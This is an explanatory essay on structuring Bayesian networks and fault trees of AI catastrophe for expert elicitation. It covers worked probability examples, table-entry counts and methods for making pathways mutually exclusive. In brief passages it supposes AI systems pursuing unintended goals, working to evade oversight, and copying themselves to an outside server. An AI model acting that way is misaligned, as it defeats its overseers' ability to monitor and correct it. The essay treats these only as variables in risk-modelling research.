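# Structuring Bayesian network and fault-tree models of AI catastrophe for expert elicitation

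## What are Bayesian networks and fault trees, and what do experts supply to them?

Bayesian networks and fault trees are two kinds of diagram for working out how likely an event is from the probabilities of the events that lead up to it. Engineers use fault trees to study how a reactor or a spacecraft could fail. Bayesian networks have wider uses, including medical diagnosis and forensic science. Researchers have recently used both to model how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, so most of the probabilities in these models have to come from experts. What a modeller can ask an expert depends on how the modeller has divided up the problem.

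*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates fault trees to the 1961 analysis of a missile launch control system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), one early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it led the agency to avoid quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised Bayesian networks in the 1980s as a language for reasoning under uncertainty.

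### A running example

Suppose a group wants to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe within a stated period. It considers three pathways, or causal routes from an initial condition to catastrophe, and assigns two causes to each. Each cause either occurs in the period or does not.

| Pathway | One cause | Probability | Other cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A dangerous model is widely available | 0.20 | Attackers defeat its safeguards | 0.10 |
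| Loss of control | AI systems pursue unintended goals | 0.10 | Oversight fails | 0.30 |
| War | Armed forces delegate decisions to AI | 0.10 | An interstate crisis occurs | 0.10 |

The numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. To keep the example simple, we first assume that the six causes are independent of each other and that catastrophe is certain when both causes on a pathway occur. Neither assumption is very believable, and a Bayesian network can do without them.

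### Conditional probability

Both diagrams rest on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. The definition is

P(x | y) = P(x and y) / P(y).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI systems pursue unintended goals in 100, and oversight also fails in 30 of those 100. The probability that oversight fails (x) given that systems pursue unintended goals (y), written P(x | y), is therefore 30/100, or 0.30. If oversight also fails in 270 of the other 900 futures, the probability is 0.30 there too, and the two events are independent, meaning that learning whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives the probability that both events occur, P(y) × P(x | y), which here is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

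P(x | y) = p means that x has probability p if y is true and you know nothing else that bears on x (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025, *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*). It does not mean that x has probability p whenever y is true. An expert who is asked for P(x | y) but silently assumes some further fact, such as that governments have reacted, estimates a different probability from the one requested.

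### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the failure that the analyst wants to explain, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The causes at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down any further, are the basic events. In between stand gates. An AND gate's output occurs if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. In words, the running example looks like this:

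- Catastrophe occurs if at least one of the following occurs (OR gate):
  - misuse, which requires that a dangerous model is widely available and that attackers defeat its safeguards (AND gate);
  - loss of control, which requires that AI systems pursue unintended goals and that oversight fails (AND gate);
  - war, which requires that armed forces delegate decisions to AI and that an interstate crisis occurs (AND gate).

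With independent inputs, an AND gate multiplies: p₁ × p₂. An OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each input does not occur, and subtracts the result from one: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So misuse has probability 0.02, loss of control 0.03 and war 0.01, and for catastrophe

P = 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 0.0589.

Adding the three probabilities gives 0.06, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which two pathways occur. Jahanian calls this sum the rare-event approximation and notes that it can overestimate. The error hardly matters when the probabilities are small, but it does when they are large. Pathways with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 would add up to 1.2, which is not a valid probability, while the exact formula gives 0.79.

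Analysts can also learn from a fault tree without any numbers by finding its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. An analyst can find these sets by hand by starting with the top event and repeatedly replacing each gate with its inputs, putting the inputs of an OR gate on separate rows and those of an AND gate on the same row. In the running example, this produces three minimal cut sets of two events each. Real systems have more. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) studies an industrial controller with three parallel channels and a voting device that takes the majority result. Its tree has 59 minimal cut sets, of which 58 are pairs and one is the voting device alone, which shows an engineer that the device has no backup. The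 running example seems to have no such weak point, since no single cause is enough for catastrophe, but only because whoever drew the tree chose AND gates.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting from one initiating event and branching forward, usually on whether each safeguard works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that begins when a developer releases a model able to devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches first on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

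In the running example, an event tree could begin with AI systems pursuing unintended goals (0.10) and then branch on whether oversight fails. The branch where oversight fails (0.30) ends in catastrophe, with probability 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the branch where it holds ends without one, with probability 0.07. Only one path through an event tree can happen, whereas several branches of a fault tree can happen together. Each event tree covers a single starting point, so this example would need three. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree behind each branch to work out how likely the safety system at that branch is to fail.

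### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a set of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has a fixed list of possible states, exactly one of which is true. An arrow runs from a parent node to a node whose probabilities depend on it, and following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node. Each node also has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. If a node has no parents, its table gives just one probability for each state.

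Drawn this way, the running example has ten yes-or-no nodes. The six causes have no parents. Each of the three pathways has an arrow from each of its two causes, and "catastrophe" has an arrow from each pathway.

The tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of states, which statisticians call the joint distribution:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ).

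This follows from the chain rule of probability plus one assumption. The chain rule lets you build up any joint probability one variable at a time, conditioning each on all the earlier ones. The assumption is that once you know a node's parents, the other earlier variables give no further information about it, so you can drop them. A missing arrow is therefore a claim about the world. The running example has no arrow between "an interstate crisis occurs" and "oversight fails", which means assuming that a crisis would not change the quality of oversight.

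Take one complete combination and work it out by hand. AI systems pursue unintended goals, oversight fails, and none of the other four causes occurs. Loss of control then occurs, misuse and war do not, and catastrophe does. The six causes contribute

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0175,

and the other four nodes contribute a factor of 1 each, because their states follow with certainty. The six causes can combine in 64 ways, and 37 of these lead to catastrophe. Add up the probabilities of all 37 and the total is 0.0589, exactly as in the fault tree.

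The match is no accident, since any fault tree translates into a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio give the steps:

1. Make each basic event a node without parents. If the same event appears in several places in the tree, make only one node for it.
2. Make a node for the output of each gate, and draw the arrows to follow the tree.
3. For an AND gate, fill the table so that the node is true with probability 1 if all its parents are true, and with probability 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, use 1 if at least one parent is true.

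The resulting tables contain only zeros and ones, so nobody has to estimate them. According to *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019), specifying the probabilities of the basic events is enough, because the gates then determine the probability of everything else. Six numbers are therefore enough here.

One reason to translate a fault tree into a Bayesian network is that the network makes it easy to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. Suppose the catastrophe has happened and you want the probability that oversight failed. If oversight fails, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.127. Multiplying this by 0.30, the prior probability that oversight fails, and dividing by 0.0589, the overall probability of catastrophe, gives 0.65. Portinale and Bobbio do the same for their controller. A given processing unit has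 a 17.5% probability of having failed by the end of the period studied, which rises to 38.4% if the whole system is down.

The other reason is that a modeller can now relax the two assumptions. The zeros and ones can give way to ordinary probabilities, which is why *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) treats Bayesian networks as a generalisation of fault trees. For the loss-of-control node this might look as follows (again with invented numbers):

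| Unintended goals? | Oversight fails? | Probability of loss of control, AND gate | Probability of loss of control, relaxed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

Under the relaxed table the pathway's probability falls from 0.03 to (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50) + (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.0164.

The causes also need not be independent. For example, systems with unintended goals might work to evade oversight. An arrow from "unintended goals" to "oversight fails" represents this dependence. Suppose oversight fails with probability 0.60 if systems have such goals and about 0.27 if they do not. Each of the six causes, taken alone, is then as likely as before, and oversight still fails with probability 0.30 overall. But with the original AND gate, the probability of loss of control doubles to 0.06, and the probability of catastrophe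 rises by half, from 0.059 to 0.088.

### Why the numbers come from experts

Portinale and Bobbio could calculate their controller's probabilities from failure rates. A processing unit fails about 4.8 times in ten million hours of operation, which gives it a 17.5% probability of failing within 400,000 hours. No such rate exists for "oversight fails" or for AI catastrophe. As Jackson and colleagues observe, modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but the events that AI risk models describe "have not occurred", and records of near misses are poor.

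Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experimental results, historical incidents and expert judgement. The first two exist for some parts of the running example, since historians can count interstate crises and testers can try to defeat a model's safeguards in a laboratory. But somebody has to judge what a laboratory result implies for real attackers over a period of years. Jackson and colleagues say benchmark scores are most useful as signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely or harmful its use would be. Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts for probabilities, is used to obtain these judgements. It still requires evidence, because experts with no data to anchor on struggle to give informed answers, so their judgements are likely to be weakest for the causes with little data, where the model depends on them most.

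### Structure first, then numbers

Experts can contribute at two stages. They can first help decide which variables the model contains, what states each can take and where the arrows go, and then give probabilities. Van der Gaag and Renooij describe the first stage as interview work, with questions such as "What could cause this effect?" They call assessing probabilities "by far the hardest task" of building a network, and add that in practice modellers go back and forth between the stages until they are satisfied with the result.

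The earlier stage, choosing the structure, deserves at least as much care, as the extra arrow showed. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and warn that structural choices are hard to revisit. Touzet and colleagues call the graph itself a strong assumption that is hard to validate. Their example of a fault tree shows how easy it is to get the structure wrong. The top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and the text joins four possible causes with one AND and two ORs, without brackets. Read in the usual way, with AND binding more tightly than OR, this means that a recommendation algorithm that amplifies the content would be enough on its own to destabilise the election, which is surely not what they meant.

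A structural mistake like this is hard to fix with better probabilities. An expert might think that an interstate crisis could lead to an AI catastrophe even if no armed force has delegated decisions to AI. The fault tree takes two probabilities from her, one for delegation and one for a crisis, and neither can express this view. She can leave it out, or she can inflate the probability of delegation so that the tree gives the overall probability she believes, but then her number is no longer her estimate of the event named on the node.

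With a relaxed table she could state her view directly, as the probability of the war pathway given a crisis and no delegation. But relaxing all three pathway nodes raises the number of probabilities to judge from six to eighteen, even if the final OR gate stays as it is. Many of the new questions are also stranger. Judging how likely oversight is to fail is already hard. To answer "How likely is loss of control if AI systems pursue unintended goals and oversight works?", the expert has to imagine a world that she may think improbable, and then estimate how likely loss of control would be in it.

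## Should several pathways to catastrophe be one node or several?

The network that needed eighteen probabilities had a separate node for each of misuse, loss of control and war. The modeller could instead have drawn a single "pathway to catastrophe" node with four states (none, misuse, loss of control and war). This merged node would take far more work to fill in, though it looks tidier and seems natural because the pathways read like possible answers to one question.

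### Counting the entries

All six causes affect the merged node, so all six are its parents. Six yes-or-no parents have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of states. For each combination, the table holds a probability for each of the merged node's four states, giving 4 × 64 = 256 entries. The four probabilities must add up to one, so experts need to judge only three per combination, or 3 × 64 = 192 in total.

With separate nodes, each pathway has two parents, four combinations and one free entry per combination, so three pathways need 12 free entries. The OR gate that joins them to "catastrophe" adds none. If an expert took five minutes over each free entry, the separate tables would take one hour and the merged table would take 16 hours. Both designs also need the probabilities of the six causes, which brings the totals to 18 entries for the separate design and 198 for the merged one.

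Merging the pathways into one node makes the questions harder to answer as well as more numerous. For a separate misuse node, the expert answers a question like "How likely is misuse to cause a catastrophe if a dangerous model is widely available and attackers defeat its safeguards?" For the merged node, she answers "How likely is misuse to be the pathway if a dangerous model is widely available, attackers don't defeat its safeguards, AI systems pursue unintended goals, oversight works, armed forces have not delegated decisions to AI, and an interstate crisis occurs?" She must then repeat this for the other 63 combinations of the six conditions.

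Each new pathway widens the gap. With two causes per pathway, the free entries are:

| Pathways | Merged node | Separate nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 20 |

In *Bayesian Networks*, a set of lecture slides based on Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's textbook, Gotshalks works through a smaller example from the book. A person may slip, may then fall forwards or backwards, and may or may not break the fall. He ends up fine, startled, bruised or with a head injury. A model with one node for all four outcomes has 89 table entries: 2 for slipping, 6 for falling, 9 for breaking the fall and 72 for the outcome. With separate nodes for the outcomes, the total drops to 33, and no table has more than 9 entries.

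Many of the 72 entries describe impossible situations. The outcome node's parents have 2, 3 and 3 states (falling and breaking the fall each have a "not applicable" state), which gives 18 combinations. Only six make sense: no slip, a slip without a fall, and a fall in either direction that the person does or doesn't break. The table still needs numbers for the other twelve, which include breaking a fall without having fallen. Gotshalks warns that merging pathways in this way can obscure the model's meaning and make it harder to elicit probabilities and explain the model.

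In *How to model mutually exclusive events based on independent causal pathways*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2016) describe a murder trial without a body, in which the defence offers several other accounts of what happened to the missing man. If one node contains all six hypotheses and has seven yes-or-no causes, its probability table has 6 × 2⁷ = 768 entries. They call the vast majority of entries in such tables "either redundant or meaningless". For instance, whether the man often swam in the sea bears only on whether he died by accident, but the table needs a separate probability of accidental death for each of the 64 combinations of the other six causes, none of which they consider relevant to accidental death.

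That last claim goes slightly too far. The probabilities of a node's states sum to one, so anything that makes an accident more likely must make some other state less likely. In the running example with the original AND gates, 27 of the 64 combinations complete no pathway, so the state is "none", and another 27 complete exactly one, so the state is that pathway. The remaining ten complete two or three pathways, and the merged node has no state for that. Somebody has to decide how to divide the probability between the completed pathways, and in those ten combinations the causes of loss of control do affect the probability of misuse. Still, a simple rule would fill in the other 54, so Fenton and colleagues are right about most of the table.

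Separate nodes also make the model easier to extend. A warning sign of loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server, needs two free entries if its parent is the loss-of-control node and four if its parent is the merged node. Adding a countermeasure against misuse as a seventh yes-or-no parent raises the number of free entries from 12 to 16 in the separate design and from 192 to 384 in the merged one. This matters to anyone using the model to compare countermeasures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a separate causal pathway for each type of catastrophe, partly to identify which measures would help against each one.

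### What the saving depends on

Splitting the node doesn't by itself reduce the number of probabilities to elicit. If each of the three separate nodes had all six causes as parents, they would need 3 × 64 = 192 free entries, as many as the merged node. The reduction comes entirely from the arrows the modeller left out, so it is only as sound as the claims that those causes don't directly affect those pathways.

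One claim is that each pathway depends only on its own two causes. For misuse, this means

P(misuse | all six causes) = P(misuse | model available, safeguards defeated).

If an expert thinks attackers would do more damage during an interstate crisis, when governments are distracted, the modeller can add an arrow from the crisis to misuse. The misuse table then grows from 4 free entries to 8, and the total from 12 to 16, so a mistake about one arrow takes little work to fix.

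The other claim is that the pathways are independent of each other once the causes are known:

P(misuse, loss of control, war | causes) = P(misuse | its causes) × P(loss of control | its causes) × P(war | its causes).

This has no effect with AND gates, because the causes already settle which pathways occur, but it does with relaxed tables. Suppose that the causes of misuse and loss of control are present, each of these pathways has probability 0.50, the causes of war are absent, and the war pathway has probability 0. If misuse and loss of control are independent, at least one occurs with probability 1 − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.75. But both may depend on how well governments respond to emergencies, which would make them tend to occur together. If they always occur together, the probability that at least one occurs is only 0.50. A common cause like this needs its own node.

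A modeller who chooses the merged node avoids both claims but makes a stronger one, that two pathways never occur together. To avoid all three, the modeller would need a probability for each of the eight combinations of pathways under each of the 64 combinations of causes, or 7 × 64 = 448 free entries. I doubt that any expert would sit through an elicitation that long.

### When one node works better

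Fenton and Neil also give a case where merging nodes is right. You have an appointment in another town and can go by car or by train. Bad weather may close the road but does not affect the train, which may run late for other reasons. A beginner might draw one yes-or-no node for "take car" and another for "take train", and connect both to "make appointment". Gotshalks points out that the table for "make appointment" then fills up with impossible combinations, and that the model allows you to take the car and the train at once. Adding intermediate nodes for "car delay" and "train delay" simplifies the table, but the model still allows you to take both.

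The solution is a single selector node, "mode of transport", with the states "car" and "train". Whether you arrive on time depends only on the pass if the state is "car", and only on the train's punctuality if the state is "train".

A single node works for mode of transport because the traveller picks one mode before anything else happens, and everything downstream depends on that choice. Some questions about AI have this form, such as whether one developer or several will be first to build a system of a given capability. But nothing selects between misuse, loss of control and war, so more than one can happen at once.

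Merging also makes sense when the pathways have the same causes. Suppose a modeller thinks that all three depend only on how capable AI systems become and how weak government controls are, each with two states. The merged node then needs 3 × 4 = 12 free entries, and so do three separate nodes. If overlaps really are impossible, the merged node has the advantage of ruling them out without additions to the model. Sharing a single cause is not enough to justify merging. If "oversight fails" became a third parent of both misuse and war, the separate nodes would need 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 free entries, which is still far below 192.

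Another reason to merge two pathways is that experts may not be able to tell them apart. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which drew answers from 75 researchers, listed war and misuse as separate scenarios. But Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts wars that AI causes or worsens as a kind of misuse. It defines misuse risks as those that come from human decisions and actions, as opposed to accidents such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. Under that definition, a government that uses AI to wage a war of extermination is misusing it. Jackson and colleagues note a similar but larger problem in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks with many overlapping entries.

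If an expert can't say whether such a war belongs under "misuse" or "war", the modeller has to combine them into one event, such as "people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe". Making them two states of one node won't help, because the expert still has to divide the probability between them. But a yes-or-no node that keeps all four causes as parents needs 16 free entries, whereas separate misuse and war nodes need 8 in total, so combining the pathways only makes the work easier if the modeller can simplify the causes too.

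### Are AI pathways mutually exclusive?

Events are mutually exclusive if no two of them can occur together. Whether pathways to an AI catastrophe are mutually exclusive depends on the question being asked. Only one pathway can cause a catastrophe first, leaving aside ties, but several can cause catastrophes in the same period. For example, an engineered pandemic could be followed by a war over who released it.

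The definition of catastrophe also affects this choice. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if the top event is extinction, it is natural to ask which pathway got there first. Catastrophes with a lower threshold can happen more than once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, a catastrophe meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years, assuming business as usual, at 10% or more for each of 18 types of AI risk. These probabilities add up to at least 180%, so they make much more sense as estimates for 18 events that could happen together than as estimates of which risk comes first. They can't serve as the probabilities of one node's states, which must add up to 100%.

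*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* took the other approach. It asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to give probabilities for five scenarios and an "other" option. This is in effect a merged node without the state "none". The scenario descriptions included exclusions to prevent overlap. The misuse scenario, for example, excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. But respondents have to remember these exclusions when they answer, and when readers questioned the survey's definitions, its authors acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios".

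Some catastrophes have no first pathway. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions feed into each other until society crosses a critical threshold. If manipulation, cyberattacks and economic shocks jointly bring down a government, it makes little sense to ask which one did it. A merged node would need another state for "several together", and separate nodes with an OR gate wouldn't capture this case because no pathway would have been enough alone.

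How much the overlap matters depends on how probable the pathways are. In the running example, two or more pathways occur together with a probability of about 0.001, so a modeller could ignore the overlap. With pathway probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, that probability is 0.35, and a merged node for "which pathways occur" would have no correct state in any of those cases.

A merged node also has to cover every possibility, because one of its states must be true. Fenton and colleagues warn about this in a legal setting. Suppose a model allows only that the defendant fired without provocation or in self-defence. Strong evidence against self-defence then raises the probability of an unprovoked shooting, even if the gun went off by accident. Similarly, in the running example, once a catastrophe is known to have occurred, evidence against loss of control would automatically raise the probability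 of misuse and war. The obvious remedy is to add a fifth state, "other", which raises the merged node's free entries from 192 to 256. This state needs careful treatment, because "other scenarios" had the highest median probability of any option, at 20%, in the survey of 75 researchers. But it is hard to say how the six listed causes would affect a pathway that nobody has described.

A modeller who needs to know which pathway comes first can find out with fewer entries than the 192-entry table. The modeller keeps the three separate nodes and defines each one to mean that the pathway would cause a catastrophe in the period if no other pathway did so first. A new node below them, "first pathway", has the four states of the merged node. If no pathway or only one occurs, the new node's state follows automatically. An expert only has to judge which pathway comes first when two occur, which takes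 one number for each of the three pairs, and when all three occur, which takes two numbers. That adds 5 free entries to the 12. This method also assumes that the order depends only on which pathways occur and not on what caused them.

With even odds in every such case, the running example gives these results:

| Pathway | Probability that it occurs | Probability that it comes first |
|---|---|---|
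| Misuse | 0.0200 | 0.0196 |
| Loss of control | 0.0300 | 0.0296 |
| War | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |

The right-hand column adds up to 0.0589, the probability of catastrophe, as it should, whereas the middle column gives the rare-event approximation of 0.06.

### The AI Safety Camp tree

It is easy to confuse exclusive events with independent ones, and a recent public model of AI risk does so. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, built an online tree that lets people enter their own probabilities and see what overall risk they imply. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains the calculation. Let E be the event of concern, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, and let A be the set of worlds in which AI makes E more likely. Then

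P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A).

The tree then splits the AI-driven worlds by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or several. It splits the single-AI worlds by whether that AI has an internal model of the danger, and then by whether it expects the danger to occur.

The team describes the branches at each level as both independent and mutually exclusive, but two events with positive probability can't be both. If A and B are independent, the probability that both occur is P(A) × P(B), which is greater than zero, but if they are exclusive, that probability is zero. Exclusive events are dependent because learning that one has occurred tells you that the other has not.

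The team's own explanation shows that the branches are exclusive. Raising the probability of one necessarily lowers the others at its level, and setting one to 100% sets the rest to zero. Perhaps the team used "independent" to mean that a user can set the risk within one branch without changing the risk within another, which is true. The formula works in any case, because it doesn't need independence. It only needs A and "not A" to be exclusive and to cover every possibility, which is true for any A.

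The word could still mislead someone who took it literally. A pessimist might give AI-driven worlds a probability of 0.6, with a 0.9 chance of catastrophe in those worlds and a 0.5 chance in the others. The two branches contribute 0.54 and 0.20, which add up to the correct total of 0.74. If she treated the branches as independent and used the OR-gate formula, she would get 1 − (0.46 × 0.80) ≈ 0.63.

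A bigger difficulty with the tree is that its branches can be mutually exclusive and still not match distinctions that experts find useful. One reader of *We made a map of the doom debate* thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will advance and whether current alignment techniques will keep working. Another said their estimate depended most on how hard alignment is and whether governments would agree to a strong enough ban treaty. A Bayesian network could represent a treaty as one node with arrows to every pathway it affects, whereas a user of the tree has to work out how the treaty changes each branch's probabilities and adjust them all in her head. The team replied to a related objection that in a structure meant for everyone, some parts will be "absolutely meaningless to some people and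 essential to others".

Project members also tried other divisions. In *are we locked into p doom*, one member describes a version that splits "dangerous AI occurs" into "model capacity" and "external environment". These are not exclusive, since a capable model can exist in an environment that favours its development. The environment branch had only two nodes, one for policy and one for continued capacity to develop AI. The member thought both could reasonably count as already certain, which made asking for their probabilities close to meaningless. Separating out a condition therefore helps only if experts are unsure about it.

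### Tests for merging or separating

A modeller can settle most cases before asking anyone for a probability:

- **Try to describe one future in which two pathways both occur.** If it's easy, they should not be states of one node, unless the node is about which comes first. If it's impossible, use a merged node or add a constraint node that rules out the overlap.
- **Draw the arrows, then count the free entries both ways.** Pathways with mostly different causes favour separate nodes. If nearly all the causes are shared, separation gains little.
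- **Read a sample question from each table to an expert.** If she ignores most of the conditions in it, the node probably has too many parents. If she asks about something the question leaves out, an arrow may be missing.
- **Give several experts the same short descriptions of catastrophes and ask them to name the pathway.** If they sort them differently, rewrite the definitions or combine the pathways.

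By the first two tests, the running example should have separate nodes. A state could use a widely available model to attack its rival during a crisis, which would complete both the misuse and war pathways, and separate nodes need only 12 free entries, which are much easier to elicit than 192. But the example may not pass the last test, because some experts would call this attack misuse, some would call it war, and some would want to count it under both.

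## How can separate pathway nodes be made mutually exclusive?

A modeller can settle whether that attack is misuse or war by counting every catastrophe under exactly one pathway. The pathways must then be mutually exclusive, as they must be if human extinction is the top event. Separate nodes are still attractive because they need only 12 free entries, but they give some probability to two pathways occurring together unless the modeller adds something to the network.

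Fenton and colleagues set two requirements for a solution:

1. If one event is true, all the others are false.
2. Each event keeps the probability it had before the modeller enforced exclusivity.

The test case has three events with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These could be the chances that misuse, loss of control and war respectively cause a catastrophe, given that one of the three does.

If the pathways had no causes in the model, the modeller could easily meet both requirements by keeping the merged node and putting a yes-or-no node below it for each state. But once the merged node has the six causes as parents, it again needs 192 free entries.

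### Linking the pathways

The modeller could instead draw an arrow from each pathway to every later one, and make a pathway false whenever an earlier one is true. In the test case, the second event can then occur only if the first does not, which has probability 0.3. To reach 0.2 overall, it needs a probability of 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 in that situation. The third needs 0.1/(1 − 0.7 − 0.2) = 1. In general, if the events have probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on,

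P(event i | no earlier event) = xᵢ / (1 − x₁ − … − xᵢ₋₁).

Fenton and colleagues print a different denominator, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xᵢ₋₁), which gives wrong probabilities from the third event onwards because it treats the earlier events as independent, although the links have made them mutually exclusive. In the test case, it would give the third event a total probability of about 0.04 instead of 0.1.

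They still reject direct links, for reasons unrelated to the formula. The i-th node has i − 1 extra parents, so its table has 2ⁱ entries even if it has no causes, or 1,024 for the tenth node. The order of the arrows is arbitrary. The links also create artificial dependence, since an arrow from misuse to war looks like a claim that misuse affects war, when the modeller only wanted to avoid counting both. If the pathways have causes, the modeller must also rework the tables for combinations of those causes with the other pathways, which separate nodes were supposed to avoid.

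### Adding a constraint node

A constraint node placed below the pathway nodes rules out unwanted combinations of pathways. In the version that Fenton and colleagues trace to a 2007 textbook by Jensen and Nielsen, the node is true if exactly one pathway is true (an "exclusive or"). The modeller sets it to true before using the model, as if somebody had observed it.

This constraint makes the events mutually exclusive, which meets the first requirement, but it fails the second because it changes their probabilities. Suppose two events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If they are independent, the first occurs alone with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the second occurs alone with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The constraint discards the cases where both or neither occur, so the first event's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845, although nobody has entered any evidence.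 In the three-event test case, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

The distortion arises because the constraint divides probability among the events in proportion to their odds, p/(1 − p), which exaggerate the gap between likely and unlikely events. Equal probabilities are not distorted, so the problem does not appear in Jensen and Nielsen's examples, which use equal probabilities.

In the running example, an exclusive-or constraint would fail for a different reason. It requires exactly one pathway to occur, so it raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.059 to 1. An "at most one" constraint avoids this and changes the pathway probabilities only slightly when the pathways are this rare. For instance, the probability of misuse falls from 0.0200 to 0.0192.

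Fenton and colleagues credit *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering* (Díez and Druzdzel, 2006) with a correction that replaces each probability x with x/(1 + x), whose odds are exactly x. The modeller enters 0.412 instead of 0.7 and 0.231 instead of 0.3, and the exclusive-or constraint turns them back into 0.7 and 0.3. However, an expert who said 0.7 will find 0.412 in the model, which makes it hard for her to check that the modeller recorded her answer correctly. If the event has causes, the modeller also has to change the entries for their combinations, and the right values are hard to determine.

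### Correcting the constraint instead of the experts' numbers

Fenton and colleagues leave the original tables unchanged and add two nodes. The first, an auxiliary node below the pathways, has one state for each event and one called "not applicable". Its table contains only zeros and ones. If exactly one event is true, the node takes that event's state, and otherwise it is "not applicable". The second is a constraint node below the auxiliary node, which the modeller sets to true. Its table gives "true" a probability of 1 − xᵢ if the auxiliary node is in the state for event i, and 0 if it is "not applicable".

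For the test case, the two tables work as follows:

| Events that occur | Auxiliary node | Probability if independent | Probability that constraint is true | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | First | 0.504 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.1512 | 0.7 |
| Second only | Second | 0.054 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.0432 | 0.2 |
| Third only | Third | 0.024 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.0216 | 0.1 |
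| None, or more than one | Not applicable | 0.418 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.216, and dividing each of them by 0.216 gives the final column.

The proof is short. The probability that event i occurs alone is xᵢ multiplied by (1 − xⱼ) for every other event j. The constraint supplies the one missing factor, (1 − xᵢ), so every product equals

xᵢ × (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ).

The long factor is the same for every event, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Only the ratios between the constraint's entries affect the result, so all the entries can be multiplied by the same constant as long as they remain valid probabilities.

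This version assumes that one of the events must happen. If the list of events is not exhaustive, the auxiliary node gets another state for "none of these", and the constraint is true in that state with probability 1 − (x₁ + … + xₙ). Fenton and colleagues call this the leak state, but in the running example it mostly covers futures without a catastrophe, and the probability is 0.94. Misuse, loss of control and war keep their probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The probability of catastrophe becomes 0.06 instead of 0.0589, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

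Software can fill in the auxiliary table, so the experts have no extra questions to answer. But the constraint table depends on the probabilities they give. If an expert changes her probability that oversight fails, the total for loss of control changes too, and the modeller has to recalculate the constraint.

### Pathways with a common cause

Fenton and colleagues say the method also does not work if the events have a common ancestor, a node from which arrows lead, directly or through other nodes, to more than one of them. Models of AI catastrophe will often include such a node. For example, rapid progress in AI could make both misuse and loss of control more likely.

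Setting the constraint to true causes the problem, because the network then updates the probabilities of the causes as if the modeller's rule were an observed fact.

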